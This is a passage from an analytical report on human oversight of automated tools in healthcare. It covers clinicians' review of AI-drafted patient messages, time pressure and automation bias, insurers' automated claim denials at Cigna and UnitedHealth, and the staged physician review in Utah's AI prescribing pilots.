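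More worryingly, only 2 per cent of the drafts that Seegmiller and colleagues generated without special instructions included questions about symptoms, compared with 36 per cent of clinicians' replies. A medical assessment appeared in 89 per cent of the drafts and 34 per cent of the clinicians' replies. In one example from the press release, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who only edited the wording of the dietary advice would not have asked that question.

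### Where a time target and careful review conflict

A clinician answering a message has to decide what the patient needs and then type the reply. A draft mainly replaces the typing. Let *w* be the time it takes to type a reply from scratch, *r* the time to read a draft and *m* the time to correct it. If the clinician thinks about the patient as carefully as before, the draft saves

*w* − *r* − *m*

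Suppose a clinician takes 90 seconds to type a reply, or 25 seconds to read an AI draft and 35 to correct it. The draft then saves 30 seconds, the figure from the Mayo pilots. Suppose also that the clinician spends 60 seconds checking the chart and deciding what to do, and that managers plan staffing around a saving of 60 seconds per message. To save the other 30 seconds, the clinician has to halve the time spent checking and deciding.

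The conflict is milder if the AI also speeds up the clinician's thinking. According to Hain's statement, the tool searches the chart for relevant information, which could save a clinician several clicks. But the clinician then depends on the model to find the right facts, and a missing fact is hard to notice in a fluent paragraph.

A hospital saves a modest amount of time if its doctors review the drafts carefully, and can save more if they review less. We don't know how many hospitals have chosen the larger savings. Mayo's projected savings of 1,500 hours put pressure on review only if managers assign those hours to other work before anyone has saved them. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* argues that the expectation of efficiency alone can leave clinicians too little time to oversee AI. Its main example comes from courts, where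 judges under heavy time pressure often followed an AI's recommendation without doing the separate review of the case file that they should have done.

Biro and colleagues did not vary their doctors' time or budget, so their results show that review can be weak but not whether cost pressure makes it weaker.

### Experiments with time pressure

The closest evidence comes from pathology. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 trained staff, including pathologists and residents, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each participant judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on screen. For half of the images in each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds.

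The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first said 20 per cent, saw the AI's estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would score 0.5. They also counted how often wrong advice led a participant to move from the right side to the wrong side of a 25 per cent threshold that matters for genetic testing.

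| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Right judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Time pressure made participants rely on the AI more, by a statistically significant amount. It did not make them abandon correct judgements for wrong AI advice more often. When they did, their errors were larger under time pressure, but this finding rests on 19 cases in each condition, and the errors varied widely.

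In the same table, participants with AI and a ten-second limit made smaller errors on average than participants with neither, which a manager could take as an argument for speed. Part of that improvement may come from practice, since everyone saw the images for the second time in the AI round. The average also doesn't show that, at the threshold, the AI's advice led participants to correct 29 wrong judgements but abandon 38 right ones.

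The overturned cases come to about 7 per cent of all estimates made with AI. That rate isn't comparable with the two thirds of faulty drafts that Biro's doctors missed, because its denominator includes all the images on which the AI was right.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the participant's own first estimate. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, but the participant's own estimate still counted for slightly more. Participants with more professional experience relied on the AI less. Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people depended more on automation when hurried and one in which they depended on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) likewise describes one experiment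 in which extra time helped people move away from wrong AI predictions and another in which it made them more willing to accept the AI's recommendations.

Wrong advice can also do damage when there is no deadline. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment, not designed to test time pressure, in which very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of images correctly when the supposed AI suggested the right category, but only 46 per cent when it suggested the wrong one.

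A reasonable guess is that cost pressure makes clinicians lean on AI somewhat more, and that much of the weakness in review would remain without it. For patient messages this is only a guess, because a ten-second countdown on a single image is very different from an inbox of eighty messages at the end of a clinic. Rosbach and colleagues themselves point out that real time pressure comes from the volume of work. Repeating Biro's simulation with a quota for half of the doctors could settle much of this.

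### Fewer drafts, better drafts and second checks

Mandal and colleagues propose that the system draft replies only to the kinds of message where clinicians are likely to use them, such as simple requests. This would remove most of the wasted reading in the example above. They did not test the proposal, but they found that staff's use of the drafts rose from 12 to 20 per cent after the health system refined its instructions to the model.

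Better models would help too. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated draft replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from two systems that the institution ran itself, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to edit them much less. Both models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The study did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe.

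Seegmiller and colleagues trained small models to cover the themes that clinicians consider important, which raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms from 2 to 29 per cent. They also suggest prompting clinicians with a theme, such as a reminder to ask about medicines, and letting them write the reply. This would save less typing time, but clinicians couldn't simply approve a finished draft.

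Better drafts mean fewer errors reach the reviewer, but may also make the reviewer less likely to notice those that remain. A second check by software isn't subject to the same lapses in attention. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built such a check, in which a language model compares a reply with similar past messages from the same institution and looks for errors from a fixed list. They found relatively more failures of clinical reasoning where drafts were used, such as not escalating a case or not telling the patient when to seek urgent help. Busy clinicians struggle to catch such omissions because they have to think of what the text leaves out.

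Patients could act as a further check if they knew AI had drafted the reply, but MHAOnline reports that several large health systems don't tell them. California has required a disclaimer on AI-generated clinical messages since January 2025, except when a licensed or certified provider has reviewed the message. This exception gives clinics a reason to keep a reviewer, but it doesn't depend on how many errors the reviewer catches, so the replies reviewed by doctors in Biro's simulation would presumably have qualified.

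## Health insurers: medical review of automated denials

A health insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for care keeps the money unless the patient appeals, whereas a hospital gains nothing when one of its doctors overlooks a mistake in an AI-drafted message. Insurers have used software to sort claims for more than a decade, and many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. This review is meant to protect patients from the insurer's financial interest in denying claims.

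### When a doctor has to decide

An insurer may check a treatment in advance (prior authorisation), during a stay in a hospital or nursing home, or after the bill arrives. Some checks are administrative, such as whether the plan includes dental care, and a clerk can do them. Others concern medical necessity, meaning whether the patient's condition calls for the treatment.

Regulators told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that they expect a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, to review a claim before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The medical director should examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical expertise. A nurse usually screens the claim first. Former insurance executives said that a denial handled this way can cost a few hundred dollars.

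Insurers have more freedom to automate approvals. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, said their software could only approve requests and physicians made all final denials on medical grounds. Their statements are reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Anthropic's usage policy similarly exempts decisions that wholly favour the individual. But software that approves the easy requests also marks the rest as doubtful. Reviewers at CVS could see the software's recommendations, although the company said it did not direct them to look.

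### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover each one. Software compares the codes on a claim with the list and marks mismatches for denial. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's medical directors then signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 of them.

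According to internal Cigna documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. ProPublica's article does not explain how the average was calculated, but at that rate the denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have occupied nearly 80 doctors full time. Three doctors made at least 264,000 of the denials. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared.

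The figure has some weaknesses. Former Cigna doctors, not the company, said that the spreadsheet counted only denials, and nobody outside Cigna knows how many claims PxDx approved in the same period. An average of 1.2 seconds also works out to a minute for a batch of fifty, which is slower than the former doctor remembered, though neither pace leaves time to read fifty files.

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx speeds up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, it added that PxDx does not use "AI or an algorithm". It also said that the review denies nobody care because it happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna denies the claim. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims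 without examining them, but declined to elaborate.

PxDx may well have sped up payment of claims with matching codes, but the complaint is about claims whose codes didn't match. Some patients had to pay. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find one. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

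PxDx led Cigna to deny many claims that it had previously paid without review. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that Cigna had paid cheap claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. In 2014, for example, Cigna was covering every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, and Cigna added it. If a conventional denial costs a few hundred dollars, Cigna would have lost money by denying these claims after a proper review, so it could profit only if the doctor's review cost almost nothing.

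The cost of a real review requirement would therefore have protected these patients, even if the reviewing doctors had agreed with every denial. It would also have protected claims for useless tests. Muney said that the list targeted care Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for such care.

### UnitedHealth's length-of-stay forecasts

nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It matches the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with similar cases among 6 million past patients, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). It then estimates the length of stay and a discharge date. Its maker, naviHealth, manages care after hospital for several insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans,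 the private alternative to Medicare. The government pays these plans a set amount per member, so a plan keeps what it does not spend. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in 2020.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps families and staff plan for discharge. According to the filing, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists judging by its examples, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who decide them using Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict". A naviHealth spokesman told reporters that the tool's forecasts "are estimates only", according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*.

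By contrast, reporters Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT found that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days forecast, and that employees were under pressure to follow the forecasts almost exactly or lose their jobs. These findings come from STAT's summary of the series in its Online Journalism Awards entry, *Denied by AI*. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1 per cent is about four hours. Nobody could meet that target for every patient, so it presumably applied to the average. Even then, a coordinator who let one patient stay a week longer than forecast would need others to leave early.

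Both accounts could be largely true. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use the forecast to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies, but have the final say on the dates. A physician might then sign every denial, while the forecast influenced which patients reached a physician and when. The coordinator, who was the one under pressure, would then make the most consequential judgement.

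One case conflicts more directly with the company's account. Ross and Herman obtained records in which a naviHealth medical director cited the forecast of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealthcare. The Senate report describes what appears to be the same patient, who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. Her attorney said the denial came on her 17th day. One case cannot show how often medical directors did this.

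### What the Senate's denial rates measure

UnitedHealthcare initially denied 8.7 per cent of requests for post-acute care (admission to a facility after a hospital stay) in 2019, 10.9 per cent in 2020, 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The insurer's denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent. The subcommittee obtained figures for the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, by type of facility.

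| Initial denials of admission requests | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Skilled nursing facilities** | | |
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.7% |
| **Inpatient rehabilitation facilities** | | |
| UnitedHealthcare | 43.6% | 71.4% |
| Humana | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| CVS | 39.3% | 48.1% |
| **Long-term acute care hospitals** | | |
| UnitedHealthcare | 53.7% | 83.7% |
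| Humana | 57.3% | 61.4% |
| CVS | 61.7% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's rise in denials is weak evidence against nH Predict, though people often cite it. The figures cover refusals to admit patients, whereas the main charge against nH Predict is that it cut stays short. About 40 per cent of the increase was in denials for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, for which UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use the tool. Humana's denial rate for nursing facilities fell slightly, although it had contracted with naviHealth since 2017. CVS denied a larger share of nursing facility requests than UnitedHealthcare every year.

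The tool may still have played some part in admissions. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 said that a coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is in hospital. The company told the subcommittee that this statement was an error if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. Its 2026 court filing says coordinators have not used nH Predict for any aspect of prior authorisation since May 2023, which suggests they used it for some aspect before then.

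In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. Staff handled cases faster and denied more of them. In its minutes, the company attributed the extra denials to evidence that earlier reviews had missed. If so, the model improved the review, but the subcommittee's report includes no independent check of those cases. The increase could equally have come from reviewers deferring to the model.

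### Why reversals are not an error rate

Social media posts often give nH Predict a "90% error rate". Potter (2026), a former insurance executive and critic of the industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the figure comes from the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. They allege that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those numbers, 1,000 denials would produce about two appeals, and nobody would know how many of the other 998 denials were wrong.

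KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports better figures, from the inspector general of the federal health department. Patients or their representatives appealed 18 per cent of denials for skilled nursing facilities, and 95 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Out of 1,000 denials, that makes 180 appeals and 171 reversals. If every reversal marks an error and every failed appeal a correct denial, the error rate is between 17 and 99 per cent, depending on how many of the 820 unchallenged denials were wrong.

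People with strong cases and persistent doctors are more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate among appeals higher than the error rate among all denials. A reversal also may not mean the denial was wrong. KFF points out that an insurer may prefer to reverse a denial before the appeal reaches an independent reviewer, because losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. On the other hand, frail patients who were wrongly denied care may be the least able to appeal.

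Reviewing a sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed, avoids these problems. The inspector general did this for denials from 2019 and found that 13 per cent of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules, according to the Senate report. This figure covers many insurers and all kinds of care, so it isn't an error rate for nH Predict either. Post-acute care was among the areas where wrongful denials were most likely.

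### What the courts have decided

The 90 per cent figure comes from *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a lawsuit that has been before a Minnesota federal court since November 2023. Gene Lokken broke a leg and an ankle at the age of 91. According to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare relied on the nH Predict algorithm to stop covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict.

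In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. Both depend on UnitedHealthcare's plan documents, in which the company told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The remaining dispute is therefore about whether the company kept a promise of human review, not whether the denials were medically right.

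No court has found that nH Predict denied anyone's care. The magistrate judge expressly left that question for later in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's March *Order* (2026). But she ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether nH Predict's designers meant it to replace physicians, on projected savings from post-acute claims, and on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code.

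Under the timetable Elkins set in May in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. The two sides also disagree over damages. The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for plans that lacked the promised review (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts decline to second-guess prices filed with a regulator.

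Humana faces a similar class action over nH Predict, and Cigna was still fighting one over PxDx in September 2026, according to Potter. The Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) against Cigna also says that roughly 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Because the same number appears in suits against two insurers, it looks like a general statistic rather than a measurement of either tool. In a document that ProPublica saw, Cigna estimated a 5 per cent appeal rate for PxDx. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna says that the claims in an earlier version of the complaint never went through PxDx. Cigna has since won a partial ruling.

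### What the law asks of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law covers algorithms and "other software" as well as AI, so Cigna could not avoid it by arguing that PxDx is neither AI nor an algorithm.

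SB 1120 regulates who decides and what they must consider, but it sets no minimum review time and no limit on cases per day. A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds would clearly violate it, but one who skims each file for ninety seconds might comply, and an inspector would struggle to prove otherwise. The law is still better than a bare signature requirement, because a regulator can test whether the doctor considered what it requires.

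State rules already required more than a doctor's signature when ProPublica published its article. California required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Maryland required doctors reviewing claims under employers' group plans to be objective and flexible. Maryland's insurance regulator said a medical director who merely rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying. Yet Cigna had been using PxDx for more than a decade. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system said the team had thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

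Enforcement seems to have been the weaker part. Cigna's monthly spreadsheets contained the evidence a regulator would have needed, but they came out only through a leak. Requiring insurers to report how many denials each reviewer handles and how long they spend on them would probably do more than adding to the rules' description of the review.

State laws may also have little force over Medicare Advantage, since federal law displaced much of the *Lokken* case. In February 2024, the federal Medicare agency told insurers that they may use AI to help predict a length of stay, but that decisions must be based on the individual patient's circumstances. The Senate report criticizes the agency for not explaining how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing the person who decides.

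### Saving on reviewers and saving on care

CVS's internal analyses separated savings on "administrative costs" (reviewers' time) from savings on "medical costs" (care it did not have to pay for). The Senate report found that savings from denials were far larger than those from automating approvals. CVS calculated that denying requests for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million in 2018. It later shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

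An insurer can save money by wrongly denying care, so *s*, the share of the harm that the deployer bears, can be negative. According to the Senate report, the average Medicare payment in 2022 was about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $1,907 for 30 days of home visits, so sending a patient home instead saves roughly $12,700. If appeals reverse 17 per cent of wrongful denials, the insurer keeps about $10,600 on average for each one. A review that catches the error loses the insurer that money, even if the review itself costs nothing.

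That estimate leaves out some costs of a wrongful denial. A patient who goes home too early may return to hospital at the insurer's expense, and lost appeals can damage a plan's rating. Some studies cited in the Senate report found that Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than others and did as well or better, so some of the care insurers refuse may be unnecessary. These factors reduce the incentive to deny care wrongly, but probably don't remove it.

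Reviewers' wages matter much more for PxDx than for nursing home denials. With $135 at stake per nerve test, whether a denial is worth making depends on the cost of a proper review, and Muney said that manual reviews would have meant hiring many more medical directors. For a nursing home stay, an hour of a physician's time would cost the insurer little compared with the stay itself. If reviewers of those stays are still hurried or pressured to follow a forecast, saving on their wages is a poor explanation.

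Pressure on reviewers can also raise denial rates without automation. In training sessions in 2021, Humana reminded reviewers that a long-term acute care hospital was a "high-cost intervention", and its denial rate for those hospitals rose from 49.5 per cent that year to 61.4 per cent in 2022. Some of the rise may reflect the end of looser pandemic rules, since the rate had been 57.3 per cent in 2019. The Senate investigators had no evidence of how far Humana used predictive software in its denials. But the reviewers it trained were human, and more time per case would not have changed what Humana had told them to look for.

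## Utah's prescribing pilots: physician review that shrinks by agreement

A deployer may be right to review less once its AI makes very few errors. In Utah, the state government and several companies have planned for this. Physicians check every prescription that a company's AI writes for the first patients, and later check only a sample.

A planned reduction in physician review differs from erosion if somebody set the conditions for it beforehand, the company has evidence that it meets them, and the company can't decide on its own to reduce review. The two pilots with the most public detail meet these three criteria to different degrees.

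### How Utah relaxes its rules

Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which opened in July 2024 according to Government Technology, can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies. Under these agreements, the state promises not to enforce certain rules for a limited time, and the company promises to follow a safety protocol and report the results. Officials use the results to work out what rules might be needed, as Banta (2026) reports in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today to help lawmakers*.

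Doctronic's pilot, which began in January 2026, was the first to cover prescriptions. Its AI can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but it can't renew controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph the bottle or label. The AI checks a prescription database, asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and refers anything outside its guidelines to a physician.

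Nolla Health went further on 5 October 2026, when its AI began issuing first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can prescribe only topical treatments, and Nolla's clinicians handle patients who need anything else, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

The terms for Doctronic come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed even though it is titled a draft. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes Nolla's own description of its stages.

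| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve every prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, two physicians each |
| Physicians review every case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Review after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
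| Performance needed to advance | Benchmarks named, but no pass marks | 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events |
| State's written approval to advance | Not mentioned | Required |
| Minimum length of first two stages | None | Four weeks, then eight |

Nolla's plan is a better example than Doctronic's of making a reduction in review conditional. Doctronic's agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate. Read literally, it would let the company stop seeking approval in advance after the 250th patient, regardless of the results for the first 250, unless the state intervened.

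Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a commentary by the law firm Dinsmore, describe a stricter threshold for Doctronic of 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so this would mean at least 2,250 approvals instead of 250 patients. It would also prevent a good record on allergy tablets from counting as evidence about the blood thinners on the list.

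### What each stage can establish

Suppose the AI makes a harmful error in a share *p* of cases. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

With no errors in 100 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3 per cent. This assumes that errors occur independently and that the reviewer catches every one. The doctors in Biro's simulation caught only about a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages. The last column shows the bound if Utah's physicians do no better.

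| Cases with no error found | Upper bound, perfect reviewer | Upper bound, reviewer who catches a third |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first stage) | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two stages) | 0.24% | 0.72% |

Nolla has two physicians review each case independently, which should help. If each catches a third of the errors, and they don't tend to miss the same ones, together they catch 56 per cent.

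Nolla can advance even if physicians disagree with the AI in 5 per cent of cases. If they disagreed in five cases out of 100, the true rate of disagreement could be about 10 per cent. Not every disagreement is an AI error, because physicians also disagree with one another. Nolla could measure how often its two reviewers agree by comparing their answers, and that rate would be a fairer standard than 95 per cent.

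Errors may not be independent either. An AI that misreads one kind of skin will probably do so repeatedly. If only five of the first 100 patients have that kind of skin, the AI could get all five right and still have a failure rate of 45 per cent among such patients.

The first stage lets the company and the state compare the AI with physicians while patients still have a doctor's protection. In the second stage, physicians still review every prescription, but a patient may have used the medicine for several days before anyone notices a mistake. That delay is probably tolerable for an acne cream but harder to accept for apixaban, a blood thinner that Doctronic's AI may renew. Too much apixaban can cause dangerous bleeding, and missed doses can allow a clot.

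In the third stage, the chance of noticing a problem depends on the sample size. If 1 per cent of prescriptions are wrong, a perfect reviewer has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 20, and a 63 per cent chance in a sample of 100. For a reviewer who catches a third of errors, the chances fall to about 6 and 28 per cent. These figures again assume that cases are independent.

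Under Nolla's 10 per cent rule, a monthly sample of 20 corresponds to 200 prescriptions. At that volume and error rate, a perfect reviewer would take five or six months on average to find the first error, and by then the AI would have written about eleven wrong prescriptions. At higher volumes the reviewer would find the first error sooner, but would still miss about nine in ten. Sampling can reveal a large deterioration in the AI, but it does little to protect individual patients.

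### Early results from the renewal pilot

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update on Doctronic, titled *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where physicians had disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

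Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, but the state has begun an independent review.

Doctronic would therefore have missed Nolla's 95 per cent target. It had done much better in the study it submitted with its application, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care consultations. Treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, relying on the earlier study to skip the first stage would have let through roughly nine renewals in every hundred that a physician would have questioned.

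Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in its first stage, and a physician was still approving every renewal, despite any weaknesses in the written thresholds. This may be because there were few cases, as the company may not yet have reached 250 patients.

### Who pays for the review

The companies pay for the physicians' time, and their prices leave little room for it. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore, and Nolla's subscription starts at a discounted $4.99 a month. At an assumed $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, so two reviews would cost about as much as Nolla earns from five months of a subscription at that price. Reviewing one case in ten would lower the average cost to $1.25 per prescription.

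A company can easily afford this loss while it is small. At $12.50 each, reviewing one renewal for each of Doctronic's first 1,250 patients would cost about $16,000. But if the service grew to 10,000 renewals a month and reviewers then found a serious fault in the sample, returning to full review would cost $125,000 a month, while fees would bring in $40,000. The pressure to avoid review would be greatest after the company had expanded, when a fault could also affect the most patients.

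The physicians' employer also benefits when they agree with the AI, because high agreement helps the company reach the cheaper stage. This incentive can matter even when reviewers are honest, since a doctor who is unsure may let the AI's answer stand. Outside checks reduce the problem. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that October's pilots came with outside evaluators. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), provides for state-vetted auditors to receive patient data.

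Nolla's contract also bars the company from using its user terms to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Doctronic's agreement leaves patients free to sue and makes the company cover claims against the state agencies. It requires Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources" but does not require it to carry insurance.

### Reporting, stopping and tightening again

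Every month, Doctronic must tell the state how many renewals its AI accepted and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the AI agreed. It must also send the state a random sample of redacted cases and any complaints. It has to report patient harm only if it "becomes aware" of it, so the figures may omit a patient who is hospitalized and never tells Doctronic. Nolla also reports monthly, and it should learn more about how its patients are doing because it checks in with them weekly.

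Either the state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company then loses its protection from enforcement. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the state can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. The state can also require more safeguards, which presumably could include a return to full review.

Nothing in Doctronic's agreement automatically tightens review after errors. Nolla's description of its stages likewise gives conditions for moving forward but none for moving back, although a physician reviews each case involving a side effect. All parties, including the company, must sign any change to Nolla's safety protocol, and the company might be reluctant to sign if full review would cost more than it earns.

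The parties could easily write an automatic rule while review is still cheap. For example, they could agree to restore full review whenever a monthly sample of 100 contains three or more errors. If reviewers made no mistakes, the rule would restore full review in 88 per cent of months if the AI's error rate had risen to 5 per cent, but in only 8 per cent of months if it was 1 per cent.

### Physicians' objections and the replies

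The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April, complaining that it had learned of Doctronic's agreement only afterwards. The letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. Doctronic's proposal had promised to share its benchmark results with the board, so it is odd that nobody consulted it about what the benchmarks should be.

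The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials pointed out that a physician approved every renewal in the first phase before it took effect, and they promised to involve the board more. This is a good answer to the charge that patients were in danger in April, but it doesn't address the later phases, when physicians no longer approve each renewal before it takes effect.

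The consumer group Public Citizen objected to those phases in particular, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that under such designs human review "becomes episodic rather than continuous". That description is accurate, but the strength of the objection depends on how often the AI errs and what other checks remain. Doctronic's patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists know which renewals came from the AI and can send doubtful ones to a doctor, though busy pharmacists face time pressure too.

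Much of the disagreement is about what the AI should be compared with. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed the advantages of access against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient, and that people who can't get a timely renewal go without their medicine. If so, a system that asks about side effects every time could be safer than current practice even if it occasionally makes errors. The pilot could test this by following similar patients who renew in the usual way, but comparing the AI only with Doctronic's physicians will not settle the question.

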